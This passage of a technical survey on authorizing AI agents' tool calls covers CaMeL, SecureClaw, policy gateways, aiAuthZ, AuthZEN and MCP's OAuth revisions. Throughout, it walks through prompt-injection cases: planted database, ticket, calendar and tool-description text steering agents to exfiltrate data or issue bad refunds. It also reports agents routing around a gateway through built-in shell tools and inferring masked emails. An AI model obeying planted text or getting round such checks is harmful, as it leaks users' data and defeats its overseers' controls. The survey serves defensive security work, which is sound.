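Peters-Gill and colleagues showed what can happen when labels don't travel with data from one agent to another. They connected three agents, each running CaMeL without policies. One coordinated the work, one queried a database and one sent messages. The user asked them to send Julie a summary of job applicants on Slack, but the database contained a planted instruction to send the data to an outside email address. The coordinator and the database agent followed their programs correctly. The coordinator then put the summary into its request to the messaging agent, which trusted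 the whole request. The messaging agent's planning model added a step that emailed the applicants' details to the attacker.

Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data separately and keeps the labels on the data. The interpreter refuses any instruction that contains text from a tool's result. On their version of AgentDojo, the average success rate of attacks was 12.9% for agents without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL running in each agent, and zero with multi-CaMeL. On a separate benchmark of industrial tasks, running CaMeL in each agent reduced the share of tasks completed by 21.6 percentage points on average, and multi-CaMeL reduced it by only another 3.2.

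A refund server could use similar labels, but it would have to trust the client that attached them. A compromised client could label the $90 from the ticket as coming from the employee. Even an honest client needs servers' help to label data correctly, since the document server records who can read a file and the client might not have that information. The labels could also reveal to the refund server what else the agent had been reading, which MCP's rule against showing servers the whole conversation is meant to prevent.

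*SecureClaw* (Ma and Schmid, 2026) describes a system of the same name that doesn't trust the software running the agent. A separate gateway stores sensitive data and gives the agent a short summary and a reference number. When the agent proposes to email an invoice, the gateway submits the complete request to a policy engine. Another program, the only one that can send the email, verifies the approval and then retrieves the invoice. If the agent changes the recipient after approval, the request fails.

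On AgentDojo with GPT-4o mini, SecureClaw lowered the attack success rate from 31.48% to 0.64%, but the share of ordinary tasks solved also fell, from 70.1% to 60.8%. SecureClaw protects against a compromised client better than CaMeL does, because CaMeL's interpreter is part of the client. But Ma and Schmid don't claim that the user wanted every action the policy allows. If the policy permits a $90 refund and planted text leads the agent to propose one, SecureClaw can ensure that exactly $90 goes to the approved account, but not that the employee chose the amount.

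## Policy gateways between client and tool server

A company with many agents may not want to rely on every client to enforce its rules, so it can put a policy gateway between the clients and the tool servers. The gateway receives each tool call, queries a decision point on whether to allow it, and then forwards or refuses it. The tool server's reply also returns through the gateway. The proxy in Uppala's experiment was a simple version that made decisions only about whole tools. A gateway can also check the arguments and remove data from the reply before it reaches the model.

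In the shop, the support assistant and a reporting agent could both reach the payment system through one gateway. The finance team could then write one set of rules for both without relying on the developers of either agent.

### An owner's limit and a tighter one for each agent

Millstone, Akidau and colleagues (2026) describe a gateway design called Out-of-Band Policy Enforcement (OBPE) in *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary*. They work at Redpanda Data, which runs a fuller version in production than the simplified one in their published tests.

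A person with access to thousands of records usually opens only the few they need, but an agent with the same credential can read them all, and the text goes straight into the model's context. OBPE therefore limits both what an agent can request and what it receives.

Two policies can apply to each call. Whoever is responsible for the data source writes the owner's policy, which limits what any agent can do. Each registered agent can also have its own policy, which a developer can use to restrict the agent further but not to restore access that the owner withheld.

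When a call arrives, the gateway identifies the agent from information that the platform attaches outside the call's arguments. If the model could supply the identity, an agent could avoid its own policy and get everything the owner allows. A connector, software for a particular upstream service, then translates the call into an action, a resource, and the records and fields involved. The gateway denies the call, permits it, or holds it for a decision outside the agent. It may narrow a permitted request before sending it. When the reply comes back, the gateway removes records that the agent shouldn't see, then removes fields from the remaining records, then masks sensitive text such as passwords.

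Suppose an agent asks for a list of issues from Jira, a program for tracking work. The two policies might combine like this:

| | Owner's policy | Agent's policy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records | Any that match the agent's query | Only those of the agent's team | The team's records that match the query |
| Maximum number | Whatever the agent requests | 100 | The lower of the two |
| Fields | Title, status, assignee | Title, status, comments | Title, status |

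The agent doesn't receive the comments, even though its own policy lists them, because the owner's policy doesn't.

### Two proofs and their assumptions

Millstone and colleagues prove that the order of the rules doesn't affect the gateway's plan for a call, and that an agent's policy can't widen what the owner allows. The second result is T(S, A) ⊆ T(S), where T(S) is the set of requests and replies that the owner's policy S allows on its own, and T(S, A) is the set still allowed once the gateway also applies the agent's policy A.

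Both results follow from how the rules combine. A record must satisfy every condition, the lowest cap applies, and a field survives only if it is on every list. These operations give the same result in any order, and adding another restriction can only shrink that result. The proofs need five assumptions:

| Assumption | What could go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| The platform sets the agent's identity, and every call and reply passes through the gateway | An agent could escape its policy or avoid the gateway altogether |
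| The gateway denies by default, and the policies stay fixed during a decision | The same call could get different answers |
| Combining two queries returns only records that match both | An extra restriction could return more records |
| The gateway drops a field from an update only if its absence leaves the stored value unchanged | A restriction could erase data |
| The gateway has trustworthy facts, and a held call can't change before someone approves it | A person could approve one action and the agent perform another |

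Neither proof establishes that the owner chose the right maximum or that the masking catches every password.

The third assumption failed in the paper's tests. The simulated service mishandled the combined query in 116 trials of the main comparison, and in 65 of those it returned a broader set of records than it should have. Leaving these trials out barely changed the overall results, but the error shows that a correct policy can still fail because of how a service interprets a query.

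### What the gateway prevented and what it cost

The evaluation tested four models (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini) on 71 tasks in simulated versions of Jira and ServiceNow, an IT support platform. It included 3,621 trials, some of them from side experiments. It mainly compared agents that had six data-handling rules in their prompt with agents that had the same rules plus the gateway.

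| Outcome | No rules | Rules in the prompt | Rules and gateway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protected data reached the model | 55.1% | 52.1% | 0.0% |
| An exact protected value appeared in the answer | 27.5% | 3.7% | 0.2% |
| A forbidden change went through | 8.1% | 5.5% | 0.0% |
| Any of these three failures | 63.3% | 57.6% | 0.2% |
| Agent completed the task | 83.2% | 79.1% | 60.9% |
| Agent completed allowed work safely | 19.1% | 22.0% | 58.9% |

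Some scenarios had more tasks than others. When Millstone and colleagues gave each scenario equal weight, the gateway reduced failures by 41.2 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 27.7 to 54.9.

Most of the failures the gateway prevented were cases of protected data reaching the model. A company that cares only about what the agent reveals or changes would benefit less, because the prompt had already reduced exact disclosures to 3.7%. However, on 20 tasks another model played an attacker who adapted its requests over up to 15 turns. In these tests, 74.9% of completed runs failed with the prompt alone and 0.9% with the gateway.

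The share of completed tasks fell from 79.1% to 60.9%, but this overstates how much legitimate work the gateway prevented. The policy was supposed to deny or hold 12 of the 71 tasks, and the judging model marked none of those complete. On the other 59, the completion rate works out to about 73%. Only five tasks involved calls that the gateway should have passed through unchanged, so the evaluation is weak evidence of how often it would obstruct ordinary work.

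The results are a good argument for filtering replies, since many records that the agent was entitled to read contained something it shouldn't see. In a separate comparison with Sonnet, 46.7% of trials had no failures with controls on calls and whole records. Removing fields raised this to 69.4%, masking whole fields and restricting updates raised it to 88.6%, and masking text within fields raised it to 100%.

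Filtering replies requires a description of what they contain. Millstone and colleagues cite a count in which only 234 of 1,856 tools on 100 popular open-source MCP servers declared the structure of their output. For the rest, someone would have to write that description and keep it up to date.

Removing a value also doesn't stop an agent from working it out. In four trials, the agent reconstructed a hidden email address from the person's name and the company's usual format. In another, the gateway hid the email field but still let the service search it, so the agent filtered records by that field and reported how many matched "yara" and "singh". Rounding the counts or limiting repeated queries might help, but the evaluation didn't test either.

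### Checking who sent the message

OBPE identifies the agent that makes a call. *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) also checks the person the agent is working for. This matters when several people can write to the same agent, because any of them can claim that the boss has approved something.

In aiAuthZ, the user's software signs each message with that user's secret key. The signature covers the text, the time, the user, the session and a single-use random number. By default, the gateway rejects messages more than five minutes old, and it rejects any reused number. The client must attach the identifier of the latest verified message to every tool call. The gateway looks up who sent that message and applies the rules for that person's role, including limits on arguments and on the number of calls.

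Kodathala tested this on nine cases from *Agents of Chaos*, a study in which 20 researchers interacted with live agents for two weeks to find their weaknesses. The full gateway blocked all nine, while a version that checked arguments without verifying the sender blocked four. In the other five, an impostor asked for a tool that the owner needed, such as a command shell. A gateway that doesn't verify the sender has to allow such a tool for everyone or no one.

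In a separate experiment, Kodathala ran each of eight attacks five times against each of 15 models, and counted a refusal only if the model never made the dangerous call.

| Attacks refused | Models |
|---|---|
| 8 of 8 | Fable 5 |
| 6 of 8 | Gemini 3.1 Pro, GLM 5.2, MiMo V2.5 Pro, MiniMax M3, Sonnet 5 |
| 5 of 8 | GPT-5 mini, Kimi K2.6, Nemotron 3 Ultra |
| 4 of 8 | GPT-5.5, Kimi K2.5, Opus 4.8 |
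| 3 of 8 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash |
| 1 of 4 | Qwen3 Max (incomplete) |

Opus 4.8 cost about 20 times as much per case as DeepSeek V4 Pro and refused only one more attack. With only eight attacks, a difference of one or two means little, but the gap between Fable 5 and the lowest-ranked models is large.

The gateway blocked every dangerous call from every model. Kodathala acknowledges that this follows from the setup, because the policy reserved those tools for the owner and the caller was someone else.

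Verifying the sender doesn't help when planted text leads the agent to make calls under the real user's identity. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, the gateway used a list of known payees to block seven calls that served the attacker. The list also blocked a legitimate first payment to a new payee, which lowered the share of ordinary tasks completed from 100% to 80%. Neither of the two models had completed an attack without the gateway, so the gateway did not lower the attack success rate in this small test.

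In the shop, the signature would prove that the employee typed "refund order 1182". Both bad refunds would carry that message's identifier. The gateway receives the employee's words, but its policy uses only the sender's identity and doesn't compare the words with the proposed refund.

### A standard question for the decision point

A gateway and its decision point may come from different companies, so they need a common format. The AuthZEN working group of the OpenID Foundation, a standards body, developed one, and the foundation's members approved it in January by 81 votes to 1, with 25 abstentions (Jordan, 2026, *Authorization API 1.0 Final Specification Approved*).

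Gazitt, Brossard and Tulshibagwale (2026), in *Authorization API 1.0*, define a request with a subject, an action, a resource and an optional context. For call B, it might look like this:

```
{
  "subject":  {"type": "user", "id": "employee-17"},
  "action":   {"name": "refund", "properties": {"amount": 90}},
  "resource": {"type": "order", "id": "1182"},
  "context":  {"agent": "support-assistant"}
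}
```

The decision point returns true or false and can add a reason. The standard doesn't specify a policy language or which program in a chain should request the decision, and it doesn't guarantee that the facts in the request are correct. Gazitt and colleagues say that the decision point has to trust the enforcement point, which carries out the decision anyway. That is a fair answer to worries about a dishonest gateway, which could ignore a denial, but an honest gateway can still pass on false information that it received from a model.

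The draft *AuthZen Profile for Model Context Protocol Tool Authorization* (Tulshibagwale and Olivier, 2026) proposes that each tool's description include a mapping from the tool call to the AuthZEN request. In one example, an agent looks up a customer. The user's identity comes from the access token, but the customer number and the support case come from the call's arguments, which the model writes. If a policy allows access only to customers connected with the current case, planted text could lead the model to name a different case. The decision point would need its own record of the agent's assignment to detect the change.

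The draft lets either the gateway or the tool server enforce the decision. A client can query the decision point in advance, but the server may not trust the client and can check again. A denial or a failure to reach the decision point must stop the call. If no program on the route reads the mapping, this check never happens, and only other controls such as OAuth scopes remain.

In July, Tulshibagwale and Olivier (2026) announced in *Getting Cozy with COAZ* that newer drafts include a default mapping for every MCP method, so that basic checks don't depend on each server's author. Two companies could still use the same format to ask different questions. In *Updated COAZ proposal*, a message to the working group's mailing list, a participant contrasts asking whether a user may call a file-reading tool with asking whether the user may read a particular file.

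*AuthZEN Access Request and Approval Profile* (McGuinness, 2026), another draft, covers actions that need someone's approval. The OpenID Foundation (2026) gives the example of an agent that attempts a large payment to a vendor. The decision point denies the payment but indicates what approval would be needed. After a manager approves, the enforcement point requests a new decision. The draft specifies that the denial stands until then. This would suit call B, since a supervisor could decide whether the customer deserved the extra $50.

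### The same call at different enforcement points

In a survey that compares six places for a check, Surapani and colleagues trace one example that shows how much the location matters. A user asks a calendar assistant to summarize the week's meetings. One invitation contains a request to send the user's salary information to an outside address. The assistant reads the calendar, which the task allows, and then proposes to look up the salary and email it.

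In their trace, the enforcement point denies both calls because the user delegated only the right to read that week's calendar and the arguments came from an untrusted invitation. The denial doesn't depend on recognising the invitation's text as an attack. The user can then review the denied email and give it one-time approval if they did want it sent.

The email would fare differently elsewhere:

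| Enforcement point | What it can tell about the email | Likely outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Guard beside the model | The tool and the recipient, but not that the address came from the invitation | Can block the email, but never sees a call that a sub-agent sends by another route |
| Wrapper around the email tool | The recipient | Can ban outside recipients, but can't distinguish this email from one the user requested |
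| Gateway at the email service | A valid token and an outside recipient | Must allow this email or ban all outside ones |
| Guard in the agent's runtime, with provenance records | The task and the source of the address | Can deny this email and allow a requested one |
| The email service itself | The request that actually arrives | Can refuse a call that avoided every earlier check |

The trace is a worked example, not an experiment, and it somewhat understates what gateways can do. A gateway in front of the salary system could apply an agent policy like OBPE's and deny the lookup, since a calendar assistant has no reason to read salaries. The later email would then contain no salary. But if the company used one general assistant for calendars and payroll questions, the gateway would have to allow salary lookups, and only the runtime could detect that this user hadn't asked for one.

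### Missed calls, stored credentials and unknown tasks

A gateway has no effect on calls that bypass it. Kodathala connected two agent programs to aiAuthZ but left their built-in shell, file and web tools on. The model used those tools to carry out the sensitive action, so the gateway never received a call. The agent in the Cline attack could run commands directly, so a gateway for MCP calls might not have helped there either.

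Kodathala suggests using a program to check for overlapping tools, blocking every network exit except the gateway, and keeping credentials on the gateway. When the gateway keeps the credentials, the agent refers to a password by name and the gateway inserts the real one only after allowing the call, so an agent that avoids the gateway has no password to use. Keeping credentials there is the most convincing remedy for a service like the payment system, but it does not protect files on the agent's own machine.

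Keeping credentials on the gateway also makes it a more valuable target. Neither OBPE nor aiAuthZ claims to withstand a compromised gateway. In aiAuthZ, the gateway also holds the users' signing keys, so someone who controlled it could forge an employee's message. Kodathala cites an attack on LiteLLM, a gateway for calls to AI models, in which users downloaded tampered versions about 47,000 times in three hours.

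The trade still seems worthwhile for many companies, because a gateway that uses fixed rules has no model for planted text to manipulate. But the payment system should keep its own limits in case the gateway fails. The gateway should also use separate credentials for each employee where it can. In GitHub's lockdown bug, for example, a shared server used one user's credentials for everyone's queries.

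A gateway usually has rules for the agent's job but not for the user's current task, and this is its hardest limitation. Like ScopeGate, it can limit the amount of a refund but can't determine whether the $90 figure came from the employee or the ticket. To determine that, it would need the call to include a trustworthy record of the employee's decision, such as the signed mandates in the Agent Payments Protocol.

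## The MCP specification: the tool server checks the token

A company may put a policy gateway in front of its tool servers, but the MCP specification assigns the main check to the tool server, which must examine the access token sent with each request. The maintainers reached this arrangement over several revisions.

The first version of the MCP specification, from November 2024, had no authorization rules, so each developer decided whether a tool server required a credential. *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times* (Dhamsania, 2026) uses the official changelogs to trace the later changes and warns that older servers may not meet the current rules.

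| Revision | Main change | Who does what |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | No authorization rules | Each developer decides |
| March 2025 | OAuth for remote servers | The tool server often issues tokens as well as checking them |
| June 2025 | The tool server becomes an OAuth resource server | An authorization server issues tokens, and the tool server checks that they are meant for it |
| November 2025 | A new way for clients to identify themselves | The authorization server checks a description that the client's developer publishes |
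| July 2026 | Issuer checks and the end of sessions | The client checks which authorization server answered, and the tool server checks who owns any stored state |

The most important change came in June 2025. According to Descope (2025), a vendor of login software, that revision replaced a set of default addresses with a metadata file in which each tool server lists the authorization server it uses. This matters because issuing tokens means signing users in, recording their consent and withdrawing access when an employee leaves. That is a lot of work for someone writing a small refund tool, and many companies already have an authorization server that does it.

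The November 2025 change dealt with a problem that ordinary OAuth rarely has. An authorization server needs to identify the client that is asking for access, and developers usually arrange this in advance with each service. But an MCP user may connect any client to any server, and the two developers may not know of each other. Model Context Protocol proposed letting a client use a web address as its identifier. The address leads to a short file about the client, including where the authorization server may send the user after sign-in. An impostor that gives ChatGPT's identifier can't have the user sent to its own website, because that website isn't in ChatGPT's file. The file shows who controls the address, but not whether the client is honest.

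These files, called Client ID Metadata Documents, are replacing an older method in which a client registered itself automatically. Model Context Protocol (2025) recommended them in November, and the July 2026 revision deprecated the older method. According to OpenAI's *Authentication* guide, ChatGPT uses them when they are available.

Adoption is uneven. InfoQ's *Azure DevOps Remote MCP Server Reaches GA* (2026) reported in August that Claude, ChatGPT and Cursor could not connect to Microsoft's new hosted server for Azure DevOps, a set of tools for software teams. Microsoft's authorization server, Entra, supported neither the old registration method nor the new one. In a charter, the Model Context Protocol project now invites implementers to report where the rules fall short with real authorization servers.

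### From the first refusal to the accepted call

Suppose an employee's client connects to the shop's remote refund server for the first time. The table shows the current procedure from the Model Context Protocol.

| Step | What happens | Who checks what |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The client sends a request without a token | The tool server finds no token and refuses the request |
| 2 | The client fetches the tool server's metadata | The client reads which authorization servers the tool server uses and chooses one |
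| 3 | The client fetches the authorization server's metadata | The client validates it and records the issuer, which is the authorization server's identifier |
| 4 | The client obtains an identifier of its own, unless it already has one | The authorization server checks the client's description |
| 5 | The client opens a browser and requests certain scopes for this tool server | The authorization server establishes who the employee is, and the employee approves or refuses |
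| 6 | The authorization server sends the browser back with a temporary code | The client checks that the code came from the issuer it recorded |
| 7 | The client exchanges the code for an access token | The authorization server checks that this client started the request |
| 8 | The client repeats its original request with the token | The tool server checks the token's validity, audience and scopes |

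The refusal in step 1 helps an honest client because it can contain the address of the tool server's metadata and the scopes that the request needs. A server can also publish the metadata at a standard location, according to Model Context Protocol (2026). The Agentic AI Foundation points out that a client with no prior knowledge of the server can find where to send the user with two fetches, and nobody has to paste in a secret.

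Step 7 relies on a technique called PKCE. Before opening the browser, the client generates a secret and sends the authorization server only a hash of it, a value from which nobody can practically recover the original. When the client redeems the code, it sends the secret, and the authorization server checks it against the hash. Someone who intercepts the code in the browser can't redeem it without the secret. According to OpenAI's guide, connecting to ChatGPT requires support for this hashed form.

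The model has no role in these steps. Most happen only at sign-in, before the agent has read the customer's ticket. Step 8 is the exception, because the client must send the token with every HTTP request and the tool server must check it every time.

### A token for one server

In steps 5 and 7, the client has to name the tool server it is requesting the token for. The authorization server records that name as the token's audience, which the tool server checks in step 8.

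This protection depends on the client, the authorization server and the tool server. The client must name the tool server even if the authorization server doesn't support the feature. If the authorization server ignores the name, the token may arrive without the right audience, and a strict tool server will reject it. It would be a mistake for a developer to fix such a connection by removing the audience check, even though that is the easiest way to get it working.

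*Securing an MCP Server on ASP.NET Core* (Kovalenko, 2026) describes what can happen without the check. A company connects its assistant to a server that lists receipts and approves expenses, and the server also accepts a token meant for the company's file service. Kovalenko's corrected server checks the token's signature, issuer, lifetime and audience.

The specification also bans a tool server from passing the client's token to another service. If the shop's refund server forwarded the employee's token to the payment system, the payment system would have to accept tokens meant for the refund server. Anyone who obtained such a token could then use it directly with the payment system and bypass the refund server's limits.

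The refund server therefore needs a separate credential for the payment system. This limits the damage from a stolen token, but it puts the refund server in much the same position as Tymshare's compiler, because it uses its own authority to move money for people who have less authority. If the credential covers every refund the shop could make, the payment system can't identify which employee a call is for unless the refund server includes that information.

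GitLab's *Advisories for Npm/@Grackle-Ai/Auth package* (2026) describes a vulnerability in Grackle, a system in which agents work on tasks. Grackle's MCP server used one key with full access for every call to the software behind it, and that software didn't check who had made the request, so most of the protection had to come from the individual tools. Several tools didn't check whether the calling agent was allowed to change the task it named, so an agent influenced by planted text could have changed other agents' tasks. Checking the token's audience wouldn't have prevented this, because the agent was calling the right server with its own valid credential.

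A tool server that signs its users in to a third-party service has another problem, because one client can benefit from consent the user gave to a different client.

### Which authorization server answered

A client may connect to many tool servers, each of which names its own authorization server. In a mix-up attack, a dishonest server tries to obtain a token for another.

Suppose the employee's client also connects to a free service for printing shipping labels, run by an attacker. The client sends the browser to the attacker's authorization server, which redirects it to the shop's real one with a request for access to refunds. The employee sees the shop's usual sign-in page and approves. The client receives an authorization code, treats it as part of the label service's sign-in, and sends it to the attacker. PKCE doesn't prevent this, because the client sends its PKCE secret along with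 the code. The attacker can then exchange both at the shop's authorization server for a token that works on the refund server.

Issuer validation is meant to stop this attack at step 6. The shop's authorization server includes its identifier in the response, and the client compares that identifier with the one recorded in step 3. The client expected the attacker's identifier and received the shop's, so it must stop before sending the code anywhere. The comparison must be exact, including capitalization and trailing slashes. If the identifiers differ, the client also must not display any error message from the response, since an attacker may have written it.

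The July 2026 revision recommends that authorization servers send the identifier but doesn't require it. A client must reject a response without the identifier if the authorization server's metadata declares support for it. Otherwise, the client proceeds. In the example, the client has only the attacker's metadata, which wouldn't declare support, so the employee is protected only if the shop's real authorization server sends the identifier. The maintainers expect to require it in a later revision, but a shop has good reason to send it before then.

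Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) adds a related rule that clients that store credentials must file them under the issuer that supplied them, and must register again if a tool server switches to a different authorization server. Otherwise, someone who tampered with the refund server's metadata could redirect the client to a false authorization server and collect its credentials. The Agentic AI Foundation says these changes make explicit the trust relationships that clients previously had to assume.

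### How scopes accumulate

The specification recommends that clients request only the scopes they need. At first sign-in, a client should request the scopes named in the tool server's refusal. If the refusal names none, the client requests every scope in the server's published list. The maintainers intend that list to contain only what basic use requires, but a server's developer might reasonably assume it should contain every scope. Clients of that server would then have full access from the start.

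If the agent later attempts a call that the token doesn't cover, the tool server should refuse it and list the missing scopes. The client then asks the authorization server for a new token and retries the call. A server can decide which scopes a call needs based on the call's arguments. The refund server could require `refunds:write` for an ordinary refund and an additional scope, perhaps `refunds:compensation`, for anything above the original price.

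This request for further scopes can also serve as a warning. If the employee asked only for a ticket summary and the client requests permission to issue refunds, something has probably gone wrong. The employee sees the request only if the authorization server prompts for approval again, usually only the first time the client requests those scopes.

When the client requests the new token, it should ask for its earlier scopes as well as the new ones. The tool server lists only the scopes for the current call, so a client that requested only those would lose its other permissions. An agent that alternated between reading orders and issuing refunds could then send the employee back to the sign-in page each time it switched.

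The effect on least privilege, the principle that a program should have only the authority its current job requires, is less welcome. An employee's day might go like this:

| Time | Task | Scope the server asks for | Scopes in the token afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | Look up an order | `orders:read` | `orders:read` |
| 10:30 | Refund an order | `refunds:write` | `orders:read`, `refunds:write` |
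| 14:00 | Correct a delivery address | `customers:write` | `orders:read`, `refunds:write`, `customers:write` |
| 16:00 | Summarise an order's history | None | `orders:read`, `refunds:write`, `customers:write` |

The last task needs only `orders:read`, but the client still has the scopes it was granted for the refund and the address change. An attacker whose planted text reaches the agent at four o'clock could use those scopes too. The client requested each scope only when it needed it, but the procedure has no step for giving one up, so each new scope increases the damage a successful injection can do.

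The wording of the rule also varies. One passage refers to scopes the authorization server previously granted, and another to scopes the client previously requested. Under the second wording, a client could ask again for a permission the employee had refused.

The accumulation has limits. The token works on only one tool server, so scopes for refunds don't add to the agent's access to GitHub. An authorization server can also grant less than a client requests. Kovalenko's example keeps a list of permitted scopes for each client, so a desktop client that should only read receipts can't gain permission to approve expenses. The shop's support assistant is supposed to issue refunds, though, so its list would include `refunds:write`.

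A client could do better by obtaining a separate token for refunds and discarding it when the task ends. The specification seems to allow this, because it lets clients handle a scope error in "other, appropriate ways". Keeping both tokens wouldn't help much, because the client would use the refund token whenever the model proposed a refund. The client would have to know when the employee's task had finished, or ask, and the employee would have to approve refunds more often. That seems acceptable for a payment tool, although it brings back the problem of users who approve without reading.

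### What the token leaves out

Authorization was optional in the June 2025 MCP specification (Model Context Protocol, 2025), and it still is. A remote server that supports authorization should follow the procedure above, but a server with no access control can still be a valid MCP server. Leaving out access control is harmless if the server only provides weather forecasts, but reckless if it issues refunds.

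The procedure also doesn't apply to local servers, which the client starts as programs on the user's computer. They normally take a credential from their environment, the settings a program receives when it starts. According to Stack Overflow (2026), the client and such a server don't explicitly authenticate to each other. The server may hold a key for an outside service, and that service can limit what the key does. This is reasonable for a programmer's personal tools, because the client and the server already run under the same person's account. It would suit the shop less well, because a payment key on every employee's computer would be available to other programs there, and the payment system couldn't tell the employees apart if they all used the same key.

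Even for remote servers, the specification places authorization at what it calls the transport level, which covers the HTTP request that carries a tool call. A tool server can meet all the requirements by checking the token and its scope, without checking whether the refund in the request is for $5 or $5,000. Tigera's *MCP's Auth Hardening* (2026) lists agent identity, authorization of individual requests, delegation and audit among the things the July revision leaves to the server's operator. The list is accurate, though Tigera sells security software and benefits from pointing out gaps.

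Like any ordinary OAuth token, the token doesn't describe the task or the ticket that the model read. A request for further scopes can establish that the employee is willing to let the client issue refunds, but not that the employee wants this particular refund.

The July revision made calls easier for a gateway to inspect. Requests now name the method and the tool in HTTP headers, and a server's developer can have selected arguments copied there too. A gateway could then limit the refund amount without reading the request body. The tool server has to verify that the headers match the body, because a request with $40 in the header and $90 in the body would otherwise get past the gateway. The revision includes a specific error for a mismatch.

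### The two refunds, with the order record

Both bad refunds pass the token check, but the tool server can do much better if it looks up order 1182 before it pays.

Kovalenko's expense server authorizes a privileged tool when the HTTP request arrives and again just before the tool has its effect. In the shop, the first check could cover the token and the scope, and the second could compare the proposed refund with the order record.

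| What the refund server checks | Call A: $90 to a stranger | Call B: $90 to the customer |
|---|---|---|
| The token alone | Allows it | Allows it |
| The order record, with refunds limited to the price paid | Refuses: wrong account | Refuses: the customer paid $40 |
| The order record, with up to $50 in compensation | Refuses: wrong account | Allows it |
| The order record, with confirmation for any compensation | Refuses: wrong account | Asks for confirmation |

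The server can stop call A using the order record alone. To decide whether to allow call B in a shop that pays compensation, the server also needs some sign that this employee decided to pay it.

The server could require the extra `refunds:compensation` scope. That would interrupt the first $90 refund, but under the rule on accumulating scopes, the client would probably still have the permission when the next planted ticket arrived. It is better for the server to ask the employee to confirm each payment. Once the employee has replied, the client repeats the call with the reply attached. The server should check that the amount and account in the repeated call match those the employee confirmed. It also has to trust that the client asked a person, because a badly designed client could let the model write the reply.

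An order record also helps prevent duplicate refunds. Once the agent refunds order 1182, the record changes, and the server can refuse a second refund. This matters more under the July revision, because when a connection breaks before the result arrives, the client must send the request again with a new identifier. If the first refund had already gone through, a server that recognised duplicates only by the request's identifier would pay twice.

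None of this would stop a full refund of some other order to the customer who paid for it, because that call matches every record.

### Handles in place of sessions

Until July 2026, a tool server could keep a session for each client by assigning it an identifier, which the client returned in a header with every request. Vaswani (2026) notes in *Migrate Sessions to Stateless Requests with MCP 2026-07-28* that these sessions were optional for servers, but an opening handshake was required. The July 2026 revision removes both sessions and the handshake.

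The reason was that a busy service runs on many machines, and with sessions it had to send each client back to the same machine or give all the machines a shared memory. Now any machine can answer any request, according to Model Context Protocol's announcement. This helps anyone running a large server. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) puts downloads of MCP's development kits at more than 400 million a month, so many servers stand to benefit.

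Some tools still need to keep information between calls. Under the new design, the server creates an identifier for the stored information, called a handle, and includes it in a tool's result. The model then supplies the handle as an ordinary argument in a later call. For example, the refund server might prepare a draft refund and return the handle `draft-77`, which the agent passes to a second tool that pays the refund.

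The model didn't need to read the old session identifier, but it has to read a handle to use it. An attacker could therefore plant an instruction in a ticket to pay `draft-78`, which belongs to another employee. The refund server must check that the user named in the token owns the draft. With this check, the payment call fails when the user doesn't own the draft, and a handle that leaks into an email or a log is of little use to anyone else. A long, random handle is harder to guess, but the server still needs the check because the model might repeat the handle somewhere public.

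A server that doesn't authenticate its users can't check who owns a handle. Anyone who has the handle can use it, so it is effectively a password that the model can read.

The owner check still passes if `draft-78` is another draft by the same employee, even if the employee didn't ask the agent to pay it. When the refund server checks the owner, it should also compare the draft with the order record again, which would at least catch a wrong account.

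Handles are also a poor basis for rules that cover a series of calls, such as Invariant Labs' one-repository rule. A manipulated model could omit the handle or request a new one, and the server might then treat the model's next call as the start of a separate task.

Servers can give a long-running job a handle that the client later uses to get the result. An earlier, experimental version could also list existing jobs, but the maintainers removed that feature because it was hard to establish who owned each job. The Agentic AI Foundation explains that listing jobs safely became tricky without sessions, because the server has to know which jobs belong together. A server could try to sort them by user, but a mistake would reveal one customer's work to another, so removing the feature was sensible.

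Caching raises a similar concern. Servers now mark some results, including the contents of files, as "public" or "private" to show whether a shared cache may store them. If a developer marked a customer's file as public by mistake, the cache could give it to another user without the tool server checking that user's token.

### The NSA's guidance

The US National Security Agency (NSA) published guidance on MCP on 20 May 2026, according to its press release (NSA, 2026). The release candidate for the July revision of the specification was locked the next day, according to Tigera. The guidance is based on the November 2025 specification, so some of its criticisms are already outdated.

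NSA's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) concludes that MCP's security depends heavily on how carefully developers implement it, because the protocol provides few guarantees. It reports that many servers have no authentication, and that servers with authentication often don't distinguish between users who may read data and users who may change or delete it. It also criticizes the protocol for not tying a session to an identity and not requiring tokens to expire or rotate.

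The July revision removed sessions, so the complaint about them no longer applies, though servers now have to do equivalent work for handles. The revision also replaced server-initiated requests with replies to a client's own call, which weakens the NSA's broader objection that MCP reverses the usual relationship between clients and servers. The complaint about tokens still mostly applies. Under the current rules, clients must protect refresh tokens, which let them obtain new access tokens without asking the user again, but the authorization server still decides whether to issue refresh tokens. A client with one could keep its accumulated scopes long after the employee's workday ends.

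The guidance also describes an attack that a token check would miss. Researchers connected a client to a trusted WhatsApp server and a malicious one, whose tool descriptions led the client to expose the user's WhatsApp messages. To avoid suspicion, the malicious server showed a harmless description when the user installed it and switched to a malicious one after its second use. The attacker didn't need a WhatsApp token, because the client already had access and made the calls itself. Audience binding keeps one server's token from working on another, but it can't stop a client from carrying data between them.

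The NSA is less precise about the GitHub demonstration. It attributes the leak to blanket access to all the user's repositories, but GitHub's server already worked with tokens limited to selected repositories when the guidance came out.

Most of the NSA's recommendations are sound, including running tools in sandboxes, logging each call with its arguments and the identities involved, and scanning company networks for unapproved MCP servers. The NSA also suggests signing messages and giving them an expiry time, so that an attacker can't alter a call on its way to the server or resend it later. Signing wouldn't help with calls A and B, because a correctly working client would sign them like any other call.

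The NSA advises developers to block or restrict the forwarding of arguments whose source is unclear or that may have come from a user. In the shop, this could keep the stranger's account number from getting from the ticket into a refund. But the refund server can't determine where the number came from, so the client would have to apply the rule, using something like CaMeL's labels.

### Which public servers follow the rules

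A requirement in the specification is useful only if servers implement it. Jan Brennenstuhl runs letsauth, an independent project that records what public servers do. Brennenstuhl's *Agent authorization, on the record* compares 39 MCP servers, including those of Airtable, Asana, Atlassian and Zoom, with 23 requirements of the July 2026 revision. By 3 November the project had observations for 611 of the 897 combinations of server and requirement, or about 68%.

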